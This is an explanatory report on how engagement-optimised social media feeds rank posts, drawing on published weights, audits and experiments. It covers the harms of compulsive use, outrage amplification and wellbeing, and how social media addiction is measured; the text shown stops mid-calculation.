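# Harms of engagement-optimised recommender systems on social media: compulsive use, distorted perception and vulnerable users

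## How does an engagement-optimised feed decide what to show?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or accounts that a platform shows to a user. On social media it fills the feed, the stream of posts that appears when someone opens Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube or X (Twitter until 2023). There are far more posts than anyone could look at, and most large platforms choose among them by engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as watching, liking, commenting, sharing and coming back to the app. The system predicts how likely a given person is to do these things with each post. It then puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top. Researchers, regulators and plaintiffs have linked this ranking to use that people cannot control, to a false picture of politics and of other people, and to the repeated exposure of children and other vulnerable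 users to harmful material.

Online shops used recommender systems before social media companies did. Amazon introduced one in the late 1990s that suggested items often bought by the same customers, and social media companies followed only in the 2010s, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Facebook's 2010 formula, EdgeRank, used no machine learning. Engineers wrote a rule to estimate how much a user cared about the person posting, set a weight by hand for each type of post (such as photos above text), and favoured newer posts. Models that learn from users' past behaviour now do most of this scoring.

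### From billions of posts to one screen

A large platform can hold billions of posts, and scoring every one for each user would take too long. The system therefore starts with a rough selection, which *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) calls candidate generation. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced X's "For You" feed through source code the company released in 2025, reports that this step leaves about 1,700 posts.

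Candidate posts from accounts the user follows are easy to look up, but finding suitable posts by strangers is harder. According to the notes to its published code, X (2026) uses one model to turn the user's history into a list of numbers and a second model to turn each post into a list of the same length. The system then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. It measures the match by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. With lists of only two numbers, a user at (0.9, 0.1) and a post at (0.8, 0.3) give 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75, while a post at (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.18 and is not retrieved. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, and the positions have no labels such as "football" or "cooking".

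A model then estimates, for every candidate post, the probability that the user will take each of several actions. X lists fifteen, including liking, replying, lingering on a post, blocking its author and reporting it. The estimates are based on how similar users have responded to similar posts, and similarity depends mostly on past behaviour. Age, sex and location help when someone has just joined, but the behavioural record soon outweighs them. Narayanan calculates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million interactions, assuming that videos average 20 seconds and half of them are skipped.

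Even so, the predictions for any single post are poor. Users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. The systems do much better in aggregate, at finding posts that large numbers of people will like and at matching unusual posts to the few who like them.

The third step turns the separate predictions into one number:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

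The platform's staff choose the weights, and so influence which kinds of post do well. In an invented example, post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment, while post B has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a comment. If a like has weight 1 and a comment weight 15, A scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 and B scores 0.04 + 0.75 = 0.79, so B goes first. If both weights are 1, A goes first, by 0.11 to 0.09. The order flips once a comment has more than 1.5 times the weight of a like, even though the posts and the user are the same.

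Weights can also be negative. X subtracts points for the predicted chance that the user will block the author, report the post or tap "not interested".

X's model scores each candidate post separately, so a post gets the same score even if nine other candidates cover the same subject. Any correction for repetition has to come afterwards. Under the settings X published in August 2026, the system halves the score of an author's second post and cuts the scores of later ones by up to three quarters. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and finally reorders the list so that neighbouring posts are less alike. Antipov (2026) reports these details in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), an account of the release on a Russian security news site.

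Before scoring posts, X removes those older than 48 hours, those the user has already seen, and those from accounts the user has blocked or muted. After scoring, it removes deleted posts, spam and gore. It then shows the remaining posts, with advertisements and suggested accounts placed between them.

The user's response then becomes training data for the next round of predictions. This loop makes the system adaptive, but also hard to predict. People pay more attention to posts at the top of the feed, so engineers have to work out how much a click reflects interest and how much it reflects position. The system also has to show some posts outside a user's known tastes, or it would never discover new interests. The loop also magnifies small differences in engagement. Narayanan suggests that if one of a creator's two posts is 10% more engaging, it might end up with a hundred times the reach.

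### What the platforms have rewarded

Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, and uploaders responded by using lurid thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time, the number of minutes the system predicts a user will watch. A video with a 0.2 chance of a click and a typical viewing of ten minutes has an expected watch time of two minutes, so it ranks above a video with a 0.5 chance and a typical viewing of two minutes, which has an expected watch time of one minute. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on completed views rather than thumbs-up clicks or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more data on views. Narayanan quotes the passage as typical of the industry, which tends to prefer whatever signal is most plentiful.

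Facebook changed its formula in January 2018, when Mosseri (2018), the head of its News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents that showed how Facebook weighted these interactions. According to a CNN Business story carried by KEYT, in the first half of 2018 a like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. A comment could count as significant with as few as five different words. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number for how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that Facebook gave reaction emoji, including the angry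 face, five times the weight of a like because it took them as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 after finding that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation, but it kept the weight of comments high.

TikTok's design is known mainly from Ben Smith's 2021 newspaper article *How TikTok Reads Your Mind*, which drew on a leaked document. Citing the article, Moehring and colleagues report that TikTok had two goals, to keep users coming back and to keep them watching. Its formula, like the others, combined predicted likes, predicted comments and expected play time. How much weight each carried is less clear.

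Twitter went further in March 2023 and published its own formula. It was the first major platform to do so, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* A like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) uses these values to simulate the system. If the post's author engaged with a reply, that reply counted as much as 150 likes. Twitter also doubled paying subscribers' scores for people who did not follow them and quadrupled them for people who did. This did not give subscribers two or four times the audience, because a score affects reach only through a long loop in which the feed shows posts and users respond to them.

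| Action | Facebook, early 2018 | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plain reshare or repost | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Comment or reply | 30 (if "significant") | 13.5 | 5 |
| One comment or reply, in likes | 30 | 27 | 10 |

All three sets of weights would rank post B in the example higher than post A, because they reward posts that draw replies and count an annoyed reply the same as any other.

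### What they disclose in 2026

The YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and Twitter designs just described show how such systems work, but they are past versions and not a reliable guide to what runs today. Platforms often adjust their weights, and Twitter changed its published table within days of releasing it.

X is now the most open of the large platforms. In January 2026 it released new code, with a ranking model adapted from the language model Grok, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and on 13 August it added the weights it uses. A predicted like has a weight of 0.5, a reply, a quotation or a private share 5, and sharing a post by copying its link 20. The negative weights are far larger: −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will take the action, and a report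 is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. X's engineers explained this the next day, after many readers had wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. In the worked example, X's August weights give B 0.27 and A 0.10. A predicted 0.001 chance of a report, which is very high, would lower B's score by 0.234 and put it behind A.

The weights have since changed. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who follows every release, the weight for "not interested" had reached −55.72 by early December. The weight for a like had also risen, to 0.708, so one "not interested" offset about 79 likes, down from about 86 in August. Mick also found that X now labels posts that fish for replies and, by X's own description, stops counting predicted replies in their favour, though one switch for this is missing from the public code.

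Published code is limited evidence of how a feed works. Bekavac and Mayer found thirteen points in the 2025 release where the running system depended on something X had withheld, including all thirty ranking weights, which the code set to zero by default. The August release included weights but not the users' data. Narayanan argues that data matter more than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same behaviour will act more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of behaviour. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

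Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes each of its systems separately. A typical page, *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*, lists significant predictions, such as how likely a comment is to be spam, and the signals used to make them. TikTok and YouTube publish general explanations of how they recommend videos. European law requires platforms to set out their main parameters in plain language, and lists like Meta's partly do this. None of these three companies appears to have published weights comparable to X's, so outsiders can learn what the systems predict but not how much each prediction affects the ranking.

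### Why time spent pays

Most social media platforms are free to use and make their money from advertising. The longer people stay, the more advertisements they see and the more data they produce. The platform can use that data to target advertisements better and so charge more for them. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing (2023) wrote that showing people engaging posts as soon as they logged in to Twitter kept them on the platform. Moehring and colleagues point out that companies also reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and that investors reward firms able to deliver large audiences.

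Platforms optimise for engagement partly because it makes money and partly because they can measure it for every post within seconds. A company that sincerely wanted its users to be happy in five years' time would still have no good way to use that goal to choose the next post. Narayanan treats engagement as a stand-in that engineers use because they can measure it, though they know it is imperfect. Platforms would still have this reason to use engagement if their business model changed.

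### From friends to strangers, and to machines

The first social feeds showed users only what the accounts they followed posted. Chronological feeds still work this way, with the newest posts first. Reshare buttons later let posts spread from person to person. Twitter added ranking in 2016. That year, TikTok's parent company launched an app in which following hardly mattered, because the system picked videos from all users. Its success led Instagram and Facebook to recommend more posts from accounts users did not follow. According to Messing, by 2023 about half the candidate posts for the ranked Twitter feed of someone who followed many people came from accounts they did not follow. People who followed few accounts could run out of posts from them. *Recommender Systems* (2026), by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists the shift from friends' posts towards recommended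 posts among the main changes since the regulator's previous paper in 2022.

The shift was partly a response to overload. Before Instagram ranked its feed, users missed 70% of the posts in it. The shift also made unfollowing an account a weaker remedy than it is in a chronological feed, because posts in a feed full of strangers are selected mostly on the basis of the user's past behaviour.

The same regulator reports that AI systems now produce or help to produce a growing share of the content. A score built on predicted responses doesn't account for who or what made a post, so a generated video that people watch to the end ranks as well as a filmed one unless the platform adds a rule against it. On TikTok, an account's most-viewed video is on average 64 times as popular as its median one, and creators already post in bulk in the hope of a hit. Generators make each attempt cheaper, which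 adds to the incentive to post in volume. It is hard to establish how much of a typical feed is generated, because that depends on detection and the platforms control the detectors. X has Grok label some posts as "slop", the common word for low-grade generated material, but Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of the label in the 2025 code.

AI is also changing how feeds rank posts. X says it has removed every hand-built feature from its system and relies on a Grok-based model to work out relevance from each user's history. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Such models may interpret a post's content better than older ones did, but they are also harder to inspect.

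### Separating the ranking from everything else

Heavy users of a feed differ from other people in age, mood, free time and much else. If they are unhappier, the feed may have made them so, or unhappy people may scroll more. To separate the feed's effect from these differences, researchers or the platform itself randomly assign some people a changed feed and leave the rest with the old one. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in every other respect, so any later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the change. Companies constantly run such experiments, which they call A/B tests.

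The length of an experiment can change its result. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. Experiments can also miss effects that spread between users, because they assume that one person's treatment does not affect another's. If a ranking rule coarsens public debate for everybody, the comparison group suffers too, and the experiment shows no difference.

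To compare results from different scales, researchers often express an effect in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how widely people differ on the outcome. Suppose people rate their wellbeing from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2 points. An effect of 0.1 s.d. is then 0.2 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that effect would lift someone from the middle of the group past about 4% of the others, while an effect of 0.5 s.d. would lift them past about 19%. Researchers usually also report a confidence interval, a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, they can't rule out that the change had no effect.

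The ranking is also separate from interface features such as infinite scroll, which loads more posts whenever the user nears the bottom, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. A feed can scroll endlessly or stop after twenty posts, whether it is ranked or chronological. Different people build the ranking and the interface, using different knowledge. According to Narayanan, psychologists' expertise goes largely into the interface, while the ranking contains little human insight into what hooks people and mostly finds patterns in behavioural data.

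In practice, infinite scroll and recommendations depend on each other. The accounts a person follows eventually run out of new posts, so an endless feed also needs posts from strangers. An experiment that moves people from a ranked feed to a chronological one therefore usually changes both the order of the posts and the pool they come from, but leaves infinite scroll in place.

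## Why can a feed that predicts behaviour well still serve people badly?

A feed ranks posts by a score that estimates what a user will do with each one. A platform that treats a high score as a sign that the user wants the post is assuming what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they value. This assumption is reasonable for someone choosing a car, but a choice on a feed takes a second, and people make it for many reasons. Engagement includes opening a comment section out of curiosity about a fight, replying to a post in anger, and picking up the phone out of habit.

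The alternative is to ask people what they want to see. Users know that this can differ from what they engage with. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished the news that draws engagement from the news an ideal feed would put first. But surveys are also flawed, because people may claim more serious tastes than they have.

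### Two selves, one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of social media built around the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. The platform in the model wants its users to be happy, but it can only observe how long they stay.

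Suppose, for simplicity, that each item has probability q of leading the user to view the next. The user always sees the first item, sees the second with probability q and the third with probability q², so the average number of items viewed is 1 + q + q² + ... = 1/(1 − q). Feed X has q = 0.9, and each item leaves the user worse off by 0.1. The user views 10 items on average, for a total value of −1. Feed Y has q = 0.5 and each item is worth +0.5, so the user views 2 items on average and gains 1. A ranker that maximises views would choose X, even though Y is better for the user.

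The full model splits q in two, because people carry on for two different reasons. An impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen and moves straight to the next if the item appeals to it. A reflective self gets a say only when the impulsive one is not interested, but it also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Kleinberg and his co-authors treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability s, and the impulsive self is hooked with probability m, which they call the content's "moreishness". Each item is worth v to the reflective self until it has had enough, and nothing after that. The time it takes could have gone to something else worth w. Then:

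expected items viewed = 1/(1 − s) + m/(1 − m)

expected value to the user = (v − w)/(1 − s) − w × m/(1 − m)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the user wanted, and the second covers the part in which the user has had enough but keeps scrolling. With s = 0.5, v = 3 and w = 1, the wanted part lasts 2 items and is worth 4. Making the content more moreish has these effects:

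| Moreishness (m) | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

A platform that watched only the middle column would see steady improvement, then a sudden collapse when the user quit. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove more generally that if moreishness is all the platform can change, the feed with the most engagement leaves the user with a value of zero.

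Zero is still better than the −1 of feed X. However, users in the full model foresee how a session will go and stay away if they expect it to leave them worse off. A feed can leave people worse off over a long period only if they misjudge it or return out of habit, and the model does not include habit formation.

In the model, engagement can sometimes be a good guide to what users value. If no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best feed available. Some moreish content is also more enjoyable on reflection, and then engagement and value rise together up to a point. The two can also diverge without impulsive use, as when a long series of instructional videos holds people for longer than the one short video that would have answered their question. Only data can show how far real feeds rely on moreish content that people value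 little on reflection.

### The Twitter audit

The most direct test, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), compared three ways of ordering tweets for the same people. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and recorded, for each one, the emotions its author expressed, the emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also answered questions about hostility and their feelings towards each side.

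The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations, or s.d.), more anxiety (0.23 s.d.) and more sadness (0.22 s.d.). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 s.d. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 s.d. In an earlier version of the paper, 62% of the political tweets the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological timeline, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. Readers felt angrier after the ranked tweets (0.27 s.d.) but also slightly happier (0.12 s.d.). They also had a worse view of the other side (0.17 s.d.) and a slightly better view of their own (0.08 s.d.).

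Users wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranking therefore added very little satisfaction, even though Twitter's own experiments had already found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the platform.

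Milli and her co-authors built the third timeline from the ten tweets each reader most wanted, out of the twenty or so that the reader had rated. This stated-preference timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based one. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same, which weakens the case for ranking by stated preference as a remedy.

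The audit covers one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also rated every tweet, which people don't do in ordinary scrolling. The chronological timeline was an imperfect baseline because people discover some of the accounts they follow in the ranked feed. The stated-preference timeline was selected from only about twenty tweets, half of them chosen for engagement, so its results may understate what a platform could do by selecting from all its posts.

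X has since replaced that ranking model, but later research points to the same conclusion. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, ranging from humility to hedonism, and compared the posts in their "For You" and "Following" feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into "For You" than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with posts they disagree with. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) adds that the effect was stronger for Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a weaker result. Participants set up feeds around values they chose, and the order of posts in those feeds was uncorrelated with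 the engagement ranking. The engagement ranking therefore neither favoured nor disfavoured the posts these users had asked for.

### Does hostility hold attention?

These audits record which posts the ranking favours. To find out whether hostile posts make people stay longer, researchers have to remove some. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) did this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube who installed a browser extension that recorded their activity. After two weeks, without notice, the extension began hiding toxic text for a randomly chosen group and continued for six weeks. It hid text if a model estimated that more than three in ten people would call it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion.

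The extension hid 7% of posts, comments and replies, which lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. An index of engagement across the three platforms fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. The drop was largest on Facebook, where people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (9.2%) and saw 27% fewer advertisements. On Twitter, they saw 6% fewer advertisements. The average toxicity of participants' own posts and comments also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

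Hiding posts from a feed tuned for engagement might reduce engagement whether or not the posts are toxic. A second experiment, with 4,120 people, helps to rule this out because it didn't use a platform's feed. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing by doing so. The researchers attributed this to curiosity. They also asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts again. There was some evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than a neutral one, which suggests they disliked it. They didn't want more for a post with swearing, and found it more entertaining than the clean version. The evidence on welfare was therefore mixed, and the abstract, revised in May 2026, still includes the finding on curiosity but no longer mentions welfare.

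Removing toxic posts from a feed can worsen users' mental health. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit. After six weeks without toxic posts, participants' symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 s.d. worse than they would otherwise have been, and the share with at least moderate symptoms was 12 percentage points higher. Hiding a similar share of non-toxic posts at random had no such effect. Loneliness rose by 0.34 s.d., and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The most likely explanation is that the filter removed friends' arguments along with strangers' abuse.

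This result complicates the case against engagement, because people may spend some of their time on unpleasant posts keeping up with people they know. It doesn't show that users need toxic content to enjoy a feed. In an experiment reported by Northwestern University (2026), a ranking that reduced the influence of extreme users cut exposure to toxic posts, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

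### The platforms' reply

Platforms respond to this criticism in two ways. First, they say they also ask people for their views. Meta says in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) that it combines predictions of behaviour with survey feedback. Second, they argue that a company which makes people unhappy will lose them. At a Los Angeles trial in February 2026 over whether Instagram and YouTube addict and harm children, Mark Zuckerberg conceded that something bad for people might increase their time on Instagram in the short term. But if they are unhappy, he said, "they're not going to use it over time" (TechRepublic, *Zuckerberg Defends Instagram in Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that profiting from decisions that are poor for people's wellbeing is bad for the company in the long run (Huamani and Ortutay,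 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*).

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey that asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests. Viewers confirmed only 48.3% of the matches identified by Meta's older rules. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%, and Meta now uses its predictions to move videos up or down in the ranking. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and engagement rose by 5.2%.

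In this case, satisfaction and engagement improved together, which was good for Reels users but also made the decision easy for Meta. A harder test would be a change that raised satisfaction but lowered engagement, and Meta's account contains no example of one. The question is also narrow, because someone can find that every video matches their interests and still regret having watched forty of them.

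Retention deserves more weight, because a long enough experiment can reveal harm that a short one misses, as Facebook's did with extra notifications. But this argument assumes that satisfaction is linked to coming back, a link Meta's researchers have tested over short periods. In *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tried to predict whether users would return the next day. Using only behaviour and background data, their model was right 78% of the time. Adding users' answers to "Was this video worth your time?" left accuracy at 78%, while adding their answers about how likely they were to come back for similar posts raised it to 83%.

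So once Meta knew how someone had behaved, asking whether a video had been worth their time did not help it predict whether they would return the next day. This is only limited evidence against the claim that dissatisfied users leave, because each answer concerned a single video and next-day data would not show resentment that builds up over months. When the team used predicted intent to return in the ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and reports of bad content fell by 1.4%, so ranking for return visits had some benefits. Bakhshi and colleagues say their results do not establish longer-run value to users.

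The trial also showed that usage figures are hard to interpret. Zuckerberg said in a deposition that time spent had been a major goal until about 2017, when the company moved to other measures (Fortune, 2026). The plaintiff's lawyer produced later internal "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per person in 2023 to 46 by 2026. According to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*, Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. In the two-selves model, the six extra minutes could mean better content or more moreish content. Kleinberg and his co-authors suggest checking whether the number of people who choose to open the app also rises. If sessions lengthen while fewer people open the app, moreishness is the likelier cause. The data for this check is mostly available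 only to the platforms.

### Why unhappy users may stay

Even if users judge their own interests perfectly, the threat of leaving only partly protects them. They leave only when the app becomes worse for them than the alternative, so a platform can reduce the app's value to them until it is no better than the alternative. In the table above, the user keeps coming back until the value has fallen from 4 to 0.

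The quality of the alternative therefore matters a lot. If the user in the table had something twice as good to do with the time, so that w = 2, the most moreishness they would accept would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, and the longest session the platform could get from 6 items to 3. A strong competitor could have this effect, but if the main rivals also rank by engagement, switching gains the user little and retention stays high at all of them.

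Competition can make things worse, because platforms compete more directly for time than for satisfaction. In the 2025 toxicity experiment, people whose toxic posts were hidden by the extension spent 1.8 more minutes a day (22%) on 38 other websites where it hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit. This was more than the 1.3 minutes Facebook lost. A platform that hid toxic posts when its competitors did not could expect to lose some of its users' time to them, along with the advertising revenue that time brings.

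The other obstacle is that people use social media because other people do. In an invented class of 30 students, each would be better off by 2 units of wellbeing if nobody used a certain app, but anyone who left alone would miss the group's plans and lose 5. So nobody leaves, and retention is high. This trap should be weaker on a feed of strangers' videos than on one where friends make plans, although people who quit TikTok still miss what their friends are talking about. Retention would look the same if the students were satisfied with the app, so some researchers have instead asked people what they would pay for everyone to quit at once.

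## Is compulsive use of social media an addiction, and how common is it?

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much money they would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and told them the researchers might act on their answers. On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to leave on their own, and Instagram users wanted $47. The amounts fell to $39 and $37 if other students at their university were also being offered money to leave.

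The students then considered shutting down the accounts of every participating student at their university, including their own. On average, TikTok users would have paid $24 for this and Instagram users $6. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something. Non-users would have paid more, $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. Users of map apps wanted to keep them even when the whole university would lose them, so the results do not reflect a general dislike of phone apps.

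The mass shutdown never took place because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up, and the researchers couldn't recruit that many at any university. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users they approached agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. The TikTok result also depends on which question users were asked, since only 33% said they would rather live in a world without it, far fewer than would have paid to close it on campus.

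Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who preferred a world without the app why they still used it. In the Instagram group, 76% mentioned fear of missing out and 11% mentioned addiction. In the TikTok group, the figures were 40% and 33%. Fear of missing out can keep even someone with perfect self-control on an app, so wishing that an app did not exist is poor evidence of addiction.

### Heavy use, habit and addiction

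Heavy use means spending many hours on social media. Someone who watches TikTok for three hours a day but stops easily when a friend calls is only a heavy user. A habit is something a person does automatically in response to a cue, such as opening Instagram whenever a lift is slow. *Media mastery and digital devices* notes that habits can take up a lot of time without dependency. Use is compulsive when someone tries to limit it and fails. Clinical addiction usually also involves symptoms such as craving and withdrawal, and it has to cause significant distress or interfere with daily life.

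Psychiatrists rely on two diagnostic manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Neither defines social media addiction as a disorder, as *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* notes. Both do include one addiction to a behaviour, gambling disorder. For video games, the ICD-11 lists gaming disorder as a medical condition, while the DSM-5-TR keeps internet gaming disorder in a separate section for conditions that need more research.

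The omission means that clinicians have no official criteria for deciding who is addicted to social media, but it doesn't prove that nobody is. Many websites suggest that such criteria exist. Of the 23 prominent sites examined in *Searching for Social Media Addiction*, nine explained how the condition is diagnosed, and only five stated that it is not an official disorder in the American manual.

### Six questions and many cut-offs

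Without official criteria, researchers estimate prevalence from questionnaires. A common one is the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, which psychologists made by replacing "Facebook" with "social media" in an earlier scale. The Bergen scale has six items, one for each component of addiction in a model by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. People rate how often each item applied to them over the past year, from 1 ("very rarely") to 5 ("very often"), so totals run from 6 to 30.

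| Component | What people rate |
|---|---|
| Salience | Thinking a lot about social media or planning how to use it |
| Tolerance | Feeling an urge to use it more and more |
| Mood modification | Using it to forget personal problems |
| Relapse | Trying to cut down without success |
| Withdrawal | Becoming restless or troubled when unable to use it |
| Conflict | Using it so much that work or studies suffer |

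Researchers have not agreed on a score that separates a problem from ordinary use. *Social media addiction in five major mental disorders* applies two rules, a liberal one that requires at least a 3 ("sometimes") on four of the six items and a conservative one that requires it on all six. *Examining the relationship between problematic social media use and caffeine use disorder* uses a total of 18. *Risk Factors Associated With Social Media Addiction* uses 24, a threshold that earlier researchers had checked against clinical diagnosis. These invented respondents show how much the choice matters:

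| Answers | Total | 3+ on four items | 3+ on all six | 18 or more | 24 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sometimes" to four items, "very rarely" to two | 14 | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Sometimes" to all six | 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Very often" to the first three, "very rarely" to the rest | 18 | No | No | Yes | No |
| "Often" to all six | 24 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third respondent thinks about social media constantly, wants more of it and uses it to forget problems, but has little trouble cutting down and reports almost no harm. A keen photographer who posts every day might answer this way. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* argues that constantly thinking about social media and wanting more of it should not count as signs of a problem, and that Griffiths's model has led researchers to treat many hobbies and daily activities as potential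 addictions.

In a nationally representative survey of 5,961 Hungarian adolescents who used social media, *Problematic Social Media Use* (Bányai, Zsila and colleagues, 2017) classed 4.5% as at risk. The statistical method grouped people with similar patterns of answers, which produced a no-risk group (78.3%), a low-risk group (17.2%) and the at-risk group. No clinician examined the students. Counting the low-risk group as well would have raised the prevalence to 21.7%.

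That range is close to what researchers find when they pool many surveys. According to *Social media addiction*, a meta-analysis by Cheng and colleagues found estimates from 0 to 82%, with averages of 5%, 13% and 25%, from the strictest classification to the loosest. *The association between fear of missing out and social media addiction*, published in 2026, still puts prevalence among users at about 24%, citing earlier research. These averages are estimates of how many users meet a questionnaire's standard for addiction, not how many have a diagnosed disorder.

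### What people do when they can limit themselves

Questionnaires depend on how people see their own behaviour, whereas Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured that behaviour directly in *Digital Addiction*. They use an economic definition of addiction, which combines self-control problems (people use more than they would have chosen in advance) with habit formation (use today raises demand for use tomorrow). Habit in this sense is broader than an automatic response to a cue, and the definition doesn't require distress or damage to daily life.

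In 2020, about 2,000 American adults with Android phones joined an experiment and installed an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day.

To test for habit formation, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, it stayed 19 minutes a day below the comparison group's for three weeks and 12 minutes below for the next three. The participants had predicted this lasting effect fairly accurately. But when they learned about the payments three weeks ahead, they hardly cut down beforehand, although doing so would have made the money easier to earn.

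A separate random draw decided who could set daily time limits on their apps. Using the limits was optional and unpaid, and many participants could override them after a delay. More than three weeks after the last survey, 78% still had limits tight enough to restrict their usual use. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which suggests they did not expect to be able to stop whenever they wanted. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the phone.

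Allcott and his co-authors combined the two results in a model. The limits initially cut use by 24.3 minutes a day, which they took as the direct effect of self-control problems. Their estimates from the bonus group imply that each extra minute of regular daily use eventually creates demand for another 0.49 minutes, and those minutes feed the habit in turn. The total is therefore:

24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

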